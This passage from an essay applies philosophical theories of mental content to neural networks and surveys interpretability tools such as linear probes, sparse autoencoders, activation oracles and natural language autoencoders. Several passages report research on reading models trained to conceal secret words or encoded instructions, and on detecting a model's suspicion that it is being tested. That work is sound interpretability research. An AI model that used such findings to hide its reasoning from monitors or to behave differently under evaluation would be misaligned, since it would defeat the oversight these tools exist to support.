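A test of the state might use 1,000 pictures, of which 300 show dogs, 20 show horses in poor light and 680 show other things. The state is active for the 320 pictures of dogs and badly lit horses. If it represents "dog", it is correct for 980 pictures. If it represents "dog or horse in poor light", it is correct for all 1,000. It carries about 0.77 bits of information on whether a picture shows a dog, and about 0.90 bits on whether it shows a dog or a badly lit horse. So a rule that assigns the content with the highest mutual information will assign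 the disjunction, and will reclassify every error as correct in the same way.

Causal role does not by itself settle what a state is about, because errors have causes and effects too. People sometimes take coyotes for dogs, so the actual role of the word "dog" includes being a response to coyotes. Block mentions an idealised role that leaves out errors, as the law of free fall leaves out friction. But physicists can say what friction is without mentioning falling bodies, and a functionalist would likewise need to say which causes produce errors without assuming what the word means.

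### Learning, selection and success

Several philosophers have looked for that independent standard in a system's past. Fred Dretske, who set out to explain representation in terms of information, used a learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain his definition, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state, under suitable background conditions. The state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. After that, it can occur when p is false, and so misrepresent.

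A neural network has an obvious learning period, which ends when its training stops. But few networks would satisfy the definition. If a classifier still makes mistakes at the end of training, its "dog" state does not guarantee that there is a dog. Some philosophers require only that the state make p more likely. This requirement is too weak on its own, because in the example above the state also raises the probability of a horse in poor light, from 2% to about 6%.

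*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also places the difficulty for Dretske's account in the learning period. Even if no badly lit horse appeared during training, one *would* have switched the state on, so arguably the state only ever carried the information that there was a dog or a badly lit horse.

Teleosemantics appeals to function instead. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it. Philosophers disagree about which part of this account determines a state's content, and so about cases like the frog's response to small moving spots. Karen Neander looks at what produces the state. Toads have a similar state, which evolution kept because it helped them catch flies, and she takes it to represent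 small, dark, moving things. Ruth Millikan looks at the *consumer*, the part of the system that uses the state. The toad's tongue and stomach benefit only when the small dark thing is food, so on Millikan's approach the state represents food.

Neander's and Millikan's approaches can assign different contents to the same state of a network. Suppose a classifier's training pictures contain grass exactly when they contain a cow, and training produces a state that responds to grass and makes the network output "cow". The network is then shown a meadow with no cow and outputs "cow". On Neander's approach, the state plausibly represents grass, so it is correct, and the error occurs later, when the network moves from grass to cow. On Millikan's approach, the later layers are the state's consumers. Their outputs were correct in training because the pictures contained cows, so the state represents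 a cow and is false of the meadow. No probe or intervention could show which description is right, because both are the same in what they imply about the state's causes and effects.

Both approaches need something to play the part of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can, because it keeps weights that reduce the network's error, much as evolution keeps traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. They don't think this difference matters, because with either process we can meaningfully speak of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

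Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a means to predicting the next word, in response to the objection that training selects a language model only for prediction and not for representation. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Their answer seems right, since evolution likewise selects for leaving descendants and still gives hearts the function of pumping blood. But it doesn't show that any particular state has the function of representing something. That would require evidence that the state helped to reduce prediction error by tracking that thing.

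Unit A in the addition network would fail this test. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would alter the error. Because the weight from A to the output is zero, changing the weights that lead into A does not alter the error, so training would not change them. Training could have made A compute x + y only if the outgoing weight was once nonzero. If it was, A resembles an organ that has lost its use, and a teleosemanticist has to decide how recent a history must be to count.

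Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory combines history with present use. A system can exploit relations between its internal states and the world. A state may correlate with something, as smoke does with fire, or a set of states may share the structure of a domain, as a map shares the layout of a city. These relations give the states content when they explain how the system succeeds at something that evolution, learning or design has stabilised. In an example of Shea's that Yetman borrows, a squirrel keeps reaching a bird feeder under changing conditions. The claim that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains all of these successes together, whereas an account in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time.

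These theories give different answers about Swampman, the accidental duplicate from the first section. A functionalist who considers only present roles will say that Swampman has beliefs as soon as he exists. Classical teleosemantics implies that he doesn't, which is hard to accept because he can apparently discuss the weather. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from the results.

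Shea's answer is less straightforward for a network whose weights came from a random number generator. Unless someone trains it, it will not learn from feedback, however many questions it answers. Perhaps it could still acquire content if people tested it, found that it worked and kept it for that reason, since this would be a kind of selection or design. A copy of a trained model doesn't raise this problem, because its weights come from the original's training. So in practice, the Swampman case is useful for testing theories of content, but it gives no reason to doubt that trained networks have content.

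### Three criteria for networks

In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned some of these ideas into criteria that researchers can test. Yetman quotes them. For a pattern of activations to represent a property in a given task:

- *Information*: the pattern must bear information about the property.
- *Use*: the system must use that information to perform the task.
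- *Misrepresentation*: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe how one might test a representation of grammatical number. Given the words "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple" as the next word. A researcher who has found what seems to be the model's representation of the number of "these" can change it from plural to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

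The edited run also looks like misrepresentation, since the state is now singular and the word is still plural. But Fodor's problem returns here, because someone could insist that the state represents "singular, or plural with an edit", which makes it correct. Rejecting this description requires a reason to treat the unedited runs as the standard. The history of training might provide one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding co-wrote, suggests another by treating errors as departures from an algorithm that the network follows only approximately.

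Not everyone thinks a separate criterion for error is necessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes, which concern beliefs rather than linguistic properties. Yetman's four conditions are information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a role in the mechanism. They also omit a criterion for error, and they do not tie a representation to one task.

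Yetman drops the tie to a particular task because a representation should help to explain many different things. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they would get between any other two points in the city. It could not explain those other journeys if it represented the streets only for the purpose of the first. Dropping the tie lets a representation explain more, but it also makes claims about representation harder to establish. Suppose that editing a model's internal state for the number of "these" changes the noun that follows but has no effect on whether the model later writes "is" or "are". Harding can say that the state represents number in choosing nouns but not in choosing verbs. On Yetman's account, one has to decide how much number-related behaviour the state must affect to count as representing number.

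The case for dropping misrepresentation also relies on maps. Shea holds that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior", but Yetman points out that someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably fail. And a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else works well for someone who drives only on highways. So a map's accuracy alone doesn't explain whether its user succeeds or fails. Similarly, a state that is "singular" exactly when the word is plural has as much mutual information with the word's number as a state that is always right.

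This seems a good argument against tying error to failure, but not for leaving error out. The map with the wrong side streets is a counterexample only because it misrepresents those streets, and Yetman's four conditions don't explain how it can do so. Suppose the state that responds to dogs and badly lit horses makes the network output "dog". The state carries information about dogs and about the disjunction "dog or badly lit horse", and the network can use both. The network's behaviour follows the disjunction at least as robustly as it follows dogs. By the four conditions, the state seems to represent both, and its response to a badly lit horse is an error only if the content is "dog". Yetman could reply that the conditions are meant to show *that* a network uses representations, and that Yetman deliberately stays neutral on what language models represent. The conditions may be enough for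 that purpose, but a researcher who wants to report that a network has got something wrong needs a further standard.

### Structure without subject matter

Even a role that leaves room for error may not determine what a state is about. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. When people on Twin Earth say "water", they seem to be talking about XYZ, even though everything in their heads plays the same role as it does in ours.

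In the small theory of thirst, whether people on Earth and Twin Earth share a belief depends on how one describes the inputs. The input was light from a glass of *water*, and Twin Earth has no water, so nobody there has a state that fits the description. If the input had been only a pattern of light on the retina, people on both planets would have the same belief. Philosophers call roles that reach out into the world *long-arm* and those that stop at the body's surface *short-arm*. Block describes two ways of dealing with Twin Earth. One can let long-arm roles determine the whole content, or let short-arm roles determine an internal factor that people on both planets share and use another theory, such as a causal one, for what their words refer to.

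Either reply changes what an experiment on activations can establish. By intervening inside a network, a researcher tests only the part of a state's causal role that lies inside the network. If content depends on a long-arm role, the researcher also has to find out how the inputs are connected to the world. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes that causal role determines the content of a network's intermediate states, but it explicitly assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content.

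In an experiment that Yetman reports, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from other parts. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that each code went with a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the score was 36%. With randomly scrambled pairs it was 13%. The model had evidently learned something about how colours are related. But that structure fitted the rotated codes as well as the real ones, so the examples were needed to settle which code went with which name.

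A language model trained only on text can be connected to the world only through that text. Some critics think this rules out any reference to cats or colours. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing causes the model's states. They add that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. These replies show that such a model's states can have a long-arm role, but they leave open Fodor's problem of which point on the causal chain the states are about, the cats or the word "cat".

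### Which connections count

If a state's content depends on *all* its causes and effects, almost no two systems will have a state with the same content, a problem philosophers call holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if pain depends partly on how it interacts with our more complicated beliefs, animals without those beliefs could not share our pains. The result would be even more awkward for networks, because a single training step usually changes a great many weights by tiny amounts. If every connection counted, each step would also change the content of every state those weights affect, and a finding about a model would be out of date as soon as anyone trained it further.

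Block sets out two replies. The first is that only some connections determine meaning, perhaps the ones that explain the rest. Someone who thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous will infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", but that inference need not be part of what "snake" means. The second is to require only similar contents, not identical ones. Similarity seems adequate for most research on networks, which mainly asks whether a finding about one model will hold for another. Choosing a subset of connections gives sharper answers but needs a principle for the choice. Harding supplies one by tying representation to a task, so that only the connections that matter for the task count, but Yetman gives up this advantage.

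Several contents may also fit one role equally well. In an example that Block summarises, Saul Kripke imagined somebody who uses "+" for a function that agrees with addition except that it gives 5 for 57 and 65. If nobody asks for that sum, the person's answers will match everybody else's. Because no digit is above 9, the two functions also agree on all 1,000 possible sets of digits in the addition network, so the network's output and unit B fit both functions equally well.

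Counterfactual roles help here, because a researcher can feed the addition network the numbers 57, 65 and 0, which it was never meant to receive, and it will output 122, which rules out Kripke's function. Ruling out a rival function would be harder in a large trained network that adds correctly up to some size and then starts making errors. One could say that it represents sums and makes mistakes with large numbers, or that it represents some other function and computes it perfectly. Its present causes and effects are the same on either description. Some philosophers would look at how the system tends to correct its answers, but Block reports the worry that two people could share these tendencies and still mean different functions.

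## How can a reading of a network's activations be checked?

Someone who says that a network represents sums but gets the large ones wrong is relying on a reading of its activations, and that reading may also be wrong. The reader may have supplied the content instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers can test for this without knowing whether or how the network uses the information.

### Training and testing a probe

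The most common reader is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, it adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations and converts the result into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Unit A of the addition network holds x + y, so a probe can detect whether x + y is above 9 with a weight of 1 on A, weights of 0 on B and C, and b set to −9.5. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, A holds 5, so w · h + b is −4.5 and the probability is about 1%. When A holds 14, it is about 99%. For a property with more than two values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe has a list of weights for each value, and the softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1.

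Researchers train the probe by adjusting w and b to reduce its loss, the average of −log p for the right answers. They then test the probe on examples that were not used in training. Without this test, the result means little. For example, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a probe that separated answers in which a model was following the user's opinion from answers in which it was not. Given one of each, the probe ranked them correctly 77% of the time. But these were the examples it had been trained on, and the researchers warn that it may have memorised some of them.

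### When the probe does the work

A high score on new examples doesn't show that the network has computed anything. A linear probe given the raw digits x, y and z, before the network has processed them, can learn the weights (1, 1, 0) and return x + y perfectly by doing the addition itself. A more flexible probe, with hidden units, could also learn to tell whether x + y is even, which no weighted sum of the digits can do.

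Many researchers prefer simple probes for this reason. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that they should prefer the best probe they can train, however complex. They treated probing as a way to estimate I(T; R), the mutual information between a property T and the activations R, which is H(T) − H(T|R). Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty, H(T|R), directly for a large network. But a probe's expected loss, H_q(T|R), can never be lower than H(T|R), so:

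I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

x + y has an entropy of 4.03 bits, so a probe with a loss of 1 bit shows that the activations carry at least 3.03 bits about it. A better probe, with a loss of 0.2 bits, raises that lower bound to 3.83 bits. The better probe always gives the closer estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the property.

A calculation on a quantity S cannot add information about any other quantity T (the data-processing inequality, I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)). The network calculates each layer from the input, so no layer carries more information about any property than the input does. In the addition network, the three digits carry 4.03 bits about x + y, and so does the hidden layer. The output carries only 1.03 bits, because a total of 9 is compatible with several values of x + y. An invertible layer, from which the input can be recovered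 exactly, carries the same amount of information about any property as the input.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT, a language model from 2018, is invertible because two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors. If so, its activations hold the same information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. The same would be true of a network with random weights, as long as it produced different vectors for different sentences.

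Their experiments compared probes on BERT with probes on a control that kept only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by no more than 12%. They concluded that most words have only one likely part of speech, which is a property of language rather than of BERT.

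Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but deny that researchers who use probes are trying to measure mutual information. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, yet only the readable version is of any use to someone without the key. They measure *usable* information instead, by allowing only probes from a chosen family V, such as linear ones:

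H_V(T|R) = the lowest expected loss of any probe in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Unit A has 1 bit of mutual information with whether x + y is even, because half of all pairs of digits have an even sum and the value of A determines whether the sum is even. But a linear probe can use 0 bits of this information, because the even and odd values of A have the same average. Processing can't create information, but it can make information usable. If a later layer had a unit that was 1 for even sums and 0 for odd ones, a linear probe on that unit would gain the full bit.

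This seems the better account of what probes are for, and it gives a reason to use simple ones, since choosing the probe family V amounts to a hypothesis about the format of the information. But a simple probe isn't enough by itself, because a linear probe can recover x + y from the raw digits too. The researcher also has to test what a layer offers beyond some baseline. Hewitt and colleagues did this by comparing a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the layer together.

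They tried this on ELMo, an older language model with one layer that depends only on the word and two that also use its context. When they probed each layer separately, the first contextual layer had 0.20 more bits of usable information about parts of speech than the word layer, and the second had 0.16 more. But a contextual layer might add information that the word layer lacks while losing some that the word layer has. When every probe also included the word layer, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the apparent gap between the two contextual layers.

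### Control tasks and description length

Another remedy is to test the probe on labels that the network cannot have learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's accuracy on this control task shows how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

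Suppose we label each value of unit A, from 0 to 18, "yes" or "no" by coin toss, and the labels happen to alternate. A probe that can memorize the label for each of the 19 values gets 100% both on whether x + y is above 9 and on the random labels, so its selectivity is zero. A linear probe on A can only choose a cut-off. It also gets 100% on the real task, but the best cut-off gets only 55% of the alternating labels right, so its selectivity is 45 percentage points.

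Low selectivity is a reason to distrust the probe's accuracy as evidence, but it doesn't show that the information is missing. For example, A does determine whether x + y is above 9, even though the probe worked by memorising.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much the probe has to learn. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to send the right answers to someone who already has the activations. The message has to include a description of the probe and any information needed to correct its predictions. The fewer bits this takes, the more of the computation the network has already done.

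For the 1,000 possible inputs to the addition network, all three of the following probes are 100% accurate:

| Labels to send | What describes the probe | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is x + y above 9? | one of 18 cut-offs on A | 5 |
| A random label for each value of A | a table with 19 entries | 19 |
| A random label for each input | a table with 1,000 entries | 1,000 |

The last probe saves no bits, since sending the labels directly would also take 1,000. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this method still requires choosing a family of probes, because the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on which ones the sender and receiver have agreed to consider.

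Most of this debate concerned parts of speech and similar labels, and researchers now run its more elaborate controls less often. In 2025 and 2026, they usually train a linear probe, test it on held-out examples and compare it with a baseline. But newer tools for reading activations are far more powerful than any probe of 2019, and they have revived the worry that the tool works out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations.

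### Labels for features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only the property its designer had in mind. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a sparse one rebuilds each activation vector by adding a few directions from a very large collection. Researchers call these directions features and try to work out what each one stands for. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that the largest sparse autoencoder in an Anthropic study had around 34 million features, too many for people to label.

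A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and proposes a label describing the feature. To test the label, a model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on each word of other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Suppose that in a passage of ten words, a feature's activity is 8 on "coffee", 6 on "coffin" and 0 on the rest. Given the label "coffee", a model predicts 10 on "coffee" and 0 on every other word. The correlation is about 0.78, which is high for a label that misses one of the two words the feature responds to. On a passage that mentions coffee but no coffins, the correlation would be 1, so the score depends on which passages the researchers use. Ronge and colleagues add that the labels are based only on the text that activates a feature, not on how the feature affects the network's behaviour.

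A more basic problem is that automatic labels can score well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues found in 2025. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a warning that a metric without a precise target may confirm structure no more meaningful than a random baseline. The information-theoretic argument may explain why this happens. A random network usually produces different activations for different words, so one of its directions can respond strongly to "coffee" and to little else. The label "coffee" then accurately describes the text that activates the direction, but not anything the network learned. Researchers can allow for this by also scoring labels on an untrained copy of the network and reporting the difference between the two scores.

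### Readers that answer in sentences

Other methods put an activation directly into a language model, without using the passages, and the model describes it. Patchscopes, for example, inserts the activation into a copy of the model it came from while the copy processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and takes the copy's continuation as the reading.

Training the copy makes it better at this. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about another model's activations. The question comes after a few placeholder tokens, for example "? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

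h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle learned three tasks from about a million examples. It answered questions about a model's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and produced up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

The third kind of training creates a problem researchers call text inversion. An oracle that has learned to reconstruct nearby text can answer a question by recovering the text and reasoning from it, as anyone with the text could. The oracle is also a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct answer may come from the prompt or from that knowledge, with the activations serving only to identify the topic.

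Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared a reader trained to answer questions about Llama's activations with an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. Both were right 64% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. With another model, Ministral, the reader scored 61% and the text-only copy 68%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to ordinary Llama. Ordinary Llama named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the reader.

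To separate what the reader had learned from what the target had learned, researchers trained target models on biographies of fictional people. When each person's details fitted the associations of their name, the reader identified the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and details were pure fantasy, the reader scored zero on all six kinds of question, although the target had learned the answers.

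The researchers also tried the reverse, with a reader that had learned the fantasy facts and a target that had not. A faithful reader should have failed, but this one gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. The 12% may be luck, because they had limited each question to at most ten possible answers, but the 45% is hard to explain unless the reader was using its own knowledge.

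Oracles don't always fail in these ways. Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training and report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that models had been trained on, as well as secrets that appear nowhere in the prompt. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another test, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The scores are modest, but text inversion can't easily explain them.

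*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports less success with the published oracles. In one test, a model received either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing. The test used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle received the activations over the same phrase from each version, and it classified the two the same way in 53 of the 54 cases. On politically sensitive topics, an oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

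The result for the neutral phrases could mean that the oracle missed a relevant difference in the activations, or that there was none at those words. A linear probe trained on the same activations could help decide between these explanations, since its success would show that the information was there.

An oracle's failure to answer is even harder to interpret. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes 16 runs in which a model had already written that the user should walk. The researchers gave an oracle the activations over those words and asked, "What answer is this model going to give?" It was right in 2 runs. When they asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" about the same activations, it was right in 11. The researchers count this as a recovery, but random guessing between the two options would get 11 or more right about one time in ten.

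*When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that some oracles with extra training failed to name a concept that a linear probe could still find in the oracle's own activations. These oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Turning a description back into an activation

For most questions about a model's inner states, there is no answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore trained a reader without one. Their autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce h again. Training rewards the pair for getting close. They measure success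 as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation would score 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can have a high FVE and still omit much of the information in an activation, as the addition network shows. If the verbaliser describes unit A only as "above 9" or "not above 9", the reconstructor minimises its squared error by outputting the average of the group described, which is 12.67 or 6 respectively. A's variance is 16.5 and the average squared error is 5.5, so the FVE is 1 − 5.5/16.5, or about 0.67. Yet the description conveys only 0.99 of the 4.03 bits needed to specify A's value.

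Another objection, from Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without describing it accurately. If A holds 5, the description "the number of fingers on one hand" would allow a perfect reconstruction, although nothing in the network relates to fingers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this risk in several ways. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French affected the reconstruction only slightly, whereas rewording should ruin it if the descriptions were a private code. They also compared the descriptions' statements about the input text with the text itself. A substantial share were false, and further training didn't reduce that share. The false statements tended to be nearly right. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance,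 the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to identify which statements were true.

A later experiment offers better evidence for cases where the text doesn't reveal the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three models that had each learned to conceal a different word. At positions where all three were processing identical text, the verbaliser named the word that the model was concealing 12% to 25% of the time. A verbaliser that only reconstructed the text could not have told the three models apart.

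Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. By the data-processing inequality, the descriptions can't have contained any information about the writers beyond what the text and the trained verbaliser supplied. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. The descriptions made some of the information usable for Qwen. But, as with a powerful probe, it is unclear whether Qwen's activations already represented the writer's native language or the verbaliser inferred it from cues in them.

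They also found that reconstructions can improve while the reading gets worse. At first, training made the descriptions more informative on every test. After about 100 rounds, they became worse at conveying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding the verbaliser for true statements reduced the number of false ones, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

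One of the newest readers produces texts that a researcher can check without trusting a judge or a reconstructor. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write texts that produce a given direction in the model under study. To check a text, a researcher runs the model under study on it and measures the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the direction, where 1 means that they point the same way. After a correction for what all activations have in common, a single text scored 0.80 on average, and the best of 64 scored 0.87. The best match found in 10 million tokens of ordinary text scored 0.60.

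The team also tested the texts on directions built from examples of known concepts. A language model shown eight of the texts picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time. It did about as well with an autoencoder's descriptions (93%) and much worse with passages found by searching (61%). But the check only establishes that a text activates the direction, so a person or model still has to identify what the texts have in common. When a language model did this for the features of a sparse autoencoder, its descriptions were worse than those it wrote from ordinary passages.

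### What an accurate reading leaves open

If a linear probe does well on new examples, beats a probe on the input and fails on random labels, then a weighted sum of the layer's activations can extract more information about the property than a weighted sum of the input can. For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, this may be enough. Joshi and colleagues would say that the property is decodable from the layer, but they hold that such evidence does not justify saying that the model represents the property there.

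One reason is that the property named in the label may occur alongside others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way. To distinguish such a state from suspicion of being tested, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but are not tests, and tests that look natural.

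Accurate readings may also explain little about why a model behaves as it does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools for reading activations help predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone, although such tools do help uncover behaviour that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

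A probe's errors are also hard to interpret, because the answer key normally records facts about the input, not what the network represents the input as. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, a state was active for every dog and also for 20 horses in poor light, so a probe for "dog" that reads this state is right 98% of the time. The network may have mistaken the 20 horses for dogs, in which case the probe read the state correctly every time. Or the state may represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case the probe has the wrong label. Testing the probe on more pictures of the same kind would give the same 98% either way, so telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what the network goes on to do with the 20 horses.

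## When is information that can be read also used?

Neuroscientists also train linear decoders, on recordings of brain activity, so they met this problem before interpretability researchers did. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against an inference it calls the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

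A reasonable defence of the dictum is that if neurons combine their inputs in something like a weighted sum, as a linear decoder does, they could extract whatever the decoder extracts. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will use any difference between two conditions, including one that the brain doesn't use. For example, decoders can use brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to tell which way the lines in a picture tilt. V1 does represent tilt, in columns of neurons that respond most strongly to the same angle. But each point in the scan covers more than a column's width, so the decoder can't be reading the columns directly. Scientists have proposed several signals it might read instead, such as responses to the edges of the picture.

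The objection is partly that representing something takes more than carrying information about it. But the decoder might also be using different information from the brain, which would be a problem even if information alone determined content.

Comparing decoding accuracy across brain areas doesn't show which area uses the information. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoders identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Failing to decode information from an area also doesn't show that the area lacks it. Recordings from single neurons show that some areas of the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but a decoder using scans of the same areas could not identify the face.

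### Silencing an area that predicts decisions

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested in macaques whether activity that predicts what an animal will do is better evidence of use. The monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second, then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in area MT respond to motion. In area LIP, firing gradually rises or falls as the evidence for one answer builds up, as one would expect if the brain made the decision there.

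A neuron's choice probability compares two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices. It is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice, so 0.5 means no connection between firing and choice. The average was 0.54 in area MT and 0.70 in area LIP.

The team then silenced each area with a drug. Without MT, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. Without LIP, it fell by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The area that predicted the choices better seemed to contribute less to them. In another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP did reduce their choices of the target on the opposite side, by about 9%.

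In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about 1.5 times as much of LIP and examined the earliest trials separately. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. Other parts of the brain had presumably taken over.

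This conflicts with Katz and colleagues' earlier experiment, which found no bias in the motion task and no sign of compensation. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which weakened the effect and let nearby neurons take over sooner. If so, a brain area can contribute to a decision and still seem unnecessary when results are averaged over a session. A trained network with fixed weights can't relearn a task during an experiment, but it may contain a second copy of the information, which would similarly hide the effect of disabling the first.

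### Information that the task never needed

With artificial networks, researchers can also control which information is useful during training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any of the judgements. A probe on a network trained on this version still told past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on a similar network, trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, was right 82.9% of the time.

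Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When the team started with random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%.

The experiment shows that tense can be read as easily from a network for which it was never useful in training as from the mixed-tense network. It doesn't show that the mixed-tense network used tense, since that network's judgements may rarely have depended on it.

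An artificial task, in which networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, gave less disputable evidence of the same thing. The team inserted the letter c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, and a probe could detect its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the comparison equally well but retained less of this useless information. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information from their input whether or not the task requires it.

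### Erasing a property

Ravichander and colleagues controlled what was useful in training, but they did not test what the finished networks used. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasing a property from a model's activations and measuring how much worse the model then did its job. Their procedure has three steps:

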